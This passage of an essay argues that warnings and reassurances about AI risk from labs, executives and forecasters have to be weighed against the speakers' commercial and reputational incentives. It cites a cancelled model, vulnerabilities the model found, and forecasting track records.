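Some of the people with the best evidence also have the most money at stake. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that he thought many people in the industry were sincere in their views on safety. He also pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable to cheaper models that anyone can download and modify. Expensive safety rules could protect the leading companies from such competitors. Newton (2026), in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, calls the laboratories poor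 messengers on safety but thinks it would be foolish to ignore them.

A company that would benefit from regulation might issue a warning whether or not the danger was real, so the warning alone has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Cancelling a valuable product is better evidence, because a company has less reason to do it for show. But Altman described the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra as normal business, on the grounds that users would not have liked the model. The two previously unknown software flaws that Astra found are better evidence still of what it can do, because the software's maintainers can check them.

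Reassurances need the same scrutiny as warnings. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz criticises the claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. Amodei needs this claim to be true to justify his company's strategy of building powerful AI to show others how to do it responsibly. He could still be right, but he has a motive to believe the claim whether or not it is true.

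Independent forecasters have interests too. Someone known for predicting rapid progress, or for dismissing it, will find it embarrassing to change position. Checking their past forecasts can partly correct for this bias. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in 2026 that its median expert was probably underestimating progress substantially, because AI systems had done better on recent tests than the experts expected. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that test scores are weak evidence of how quickly AI will change the world outside the laboratory. To settle that dispute, forecasters would need to predict outcomes closer to real-world change, such as whether AI agents will complete a month-long research project without human help by the end of 2027, and how many companies will then be using them.
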